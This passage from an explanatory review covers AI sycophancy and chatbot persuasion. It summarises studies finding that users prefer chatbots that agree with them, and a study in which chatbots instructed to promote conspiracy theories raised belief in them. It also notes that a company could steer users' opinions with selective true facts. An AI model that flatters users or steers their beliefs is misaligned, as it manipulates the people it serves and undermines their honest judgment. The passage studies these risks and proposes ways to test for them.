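Users might abandon an assistant that challenges them for one that doesn't. Cheng and colleagues warn that people's preference for sycophantic models creates "perverse incentives" to keep the models sycophantic. Kim's participants were most satisfied with the chatbot that shared their party and their opinion, and Song's participants trusted the opposing chatbot least.

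Much seems to depend on how the assistant disagrees. Hruschka and Appel's participants were far more willing to return to the receptive chatbot than to the blunt one, even though both argued against them. The difference was 1.35 standard deviations, one of the largest effects in this area of research. But participants weren't offered a chatbot that agreed with them, so we don't know whether politeness would be enough to keep them from choosing one.

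In a survey of more than 2,000 people across 70 countries, 77% wished that AI were better at providing alternative viewpoints and corrections, according to Tech and Social Cohesion's *Designed to Agree*. People may like the idea of being challenged more than the experience. A company could test this by giving users a setting that adds the strongest opposing argument to replies and counting how many keep it on after a month.

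### Steering people's opinions

Chatbots can strengthen false beliefs as well as weaken them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues had chatbots discuss conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about them. Chatbots told to argue for a theory raised belief in it about as much as chatbots told to argue against it lowered belief. Participants thought the chatbots promoting the theories gave better arguments than the others and were no more biased.

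Requiring the chatbot to use accurate arguments cut the rise in belief in conspiracy theories by about two-thirds, and its arguments against the theories remained about as effective. One newer model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote the theories. These safeguards work because most conspiracy theories need false evidence. They would help much less on a question such as remote work, where a company could steer people using only true facts, as the truthful but sycophantic chatbot did in Chandra's simulation. The company could also steer people by deciding whose opinions its chatbot challenges.

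Outsiders could test whether an assistant challenges users on opposite sides equally strongly by sending it the same question from each side and comparing its replies. Developers could also have the assistant say that it is about to give the other side and let the user decline, since in *Just the Facts*, telling people that the AI would try to change their minds didn't noticeably weaken its effect.
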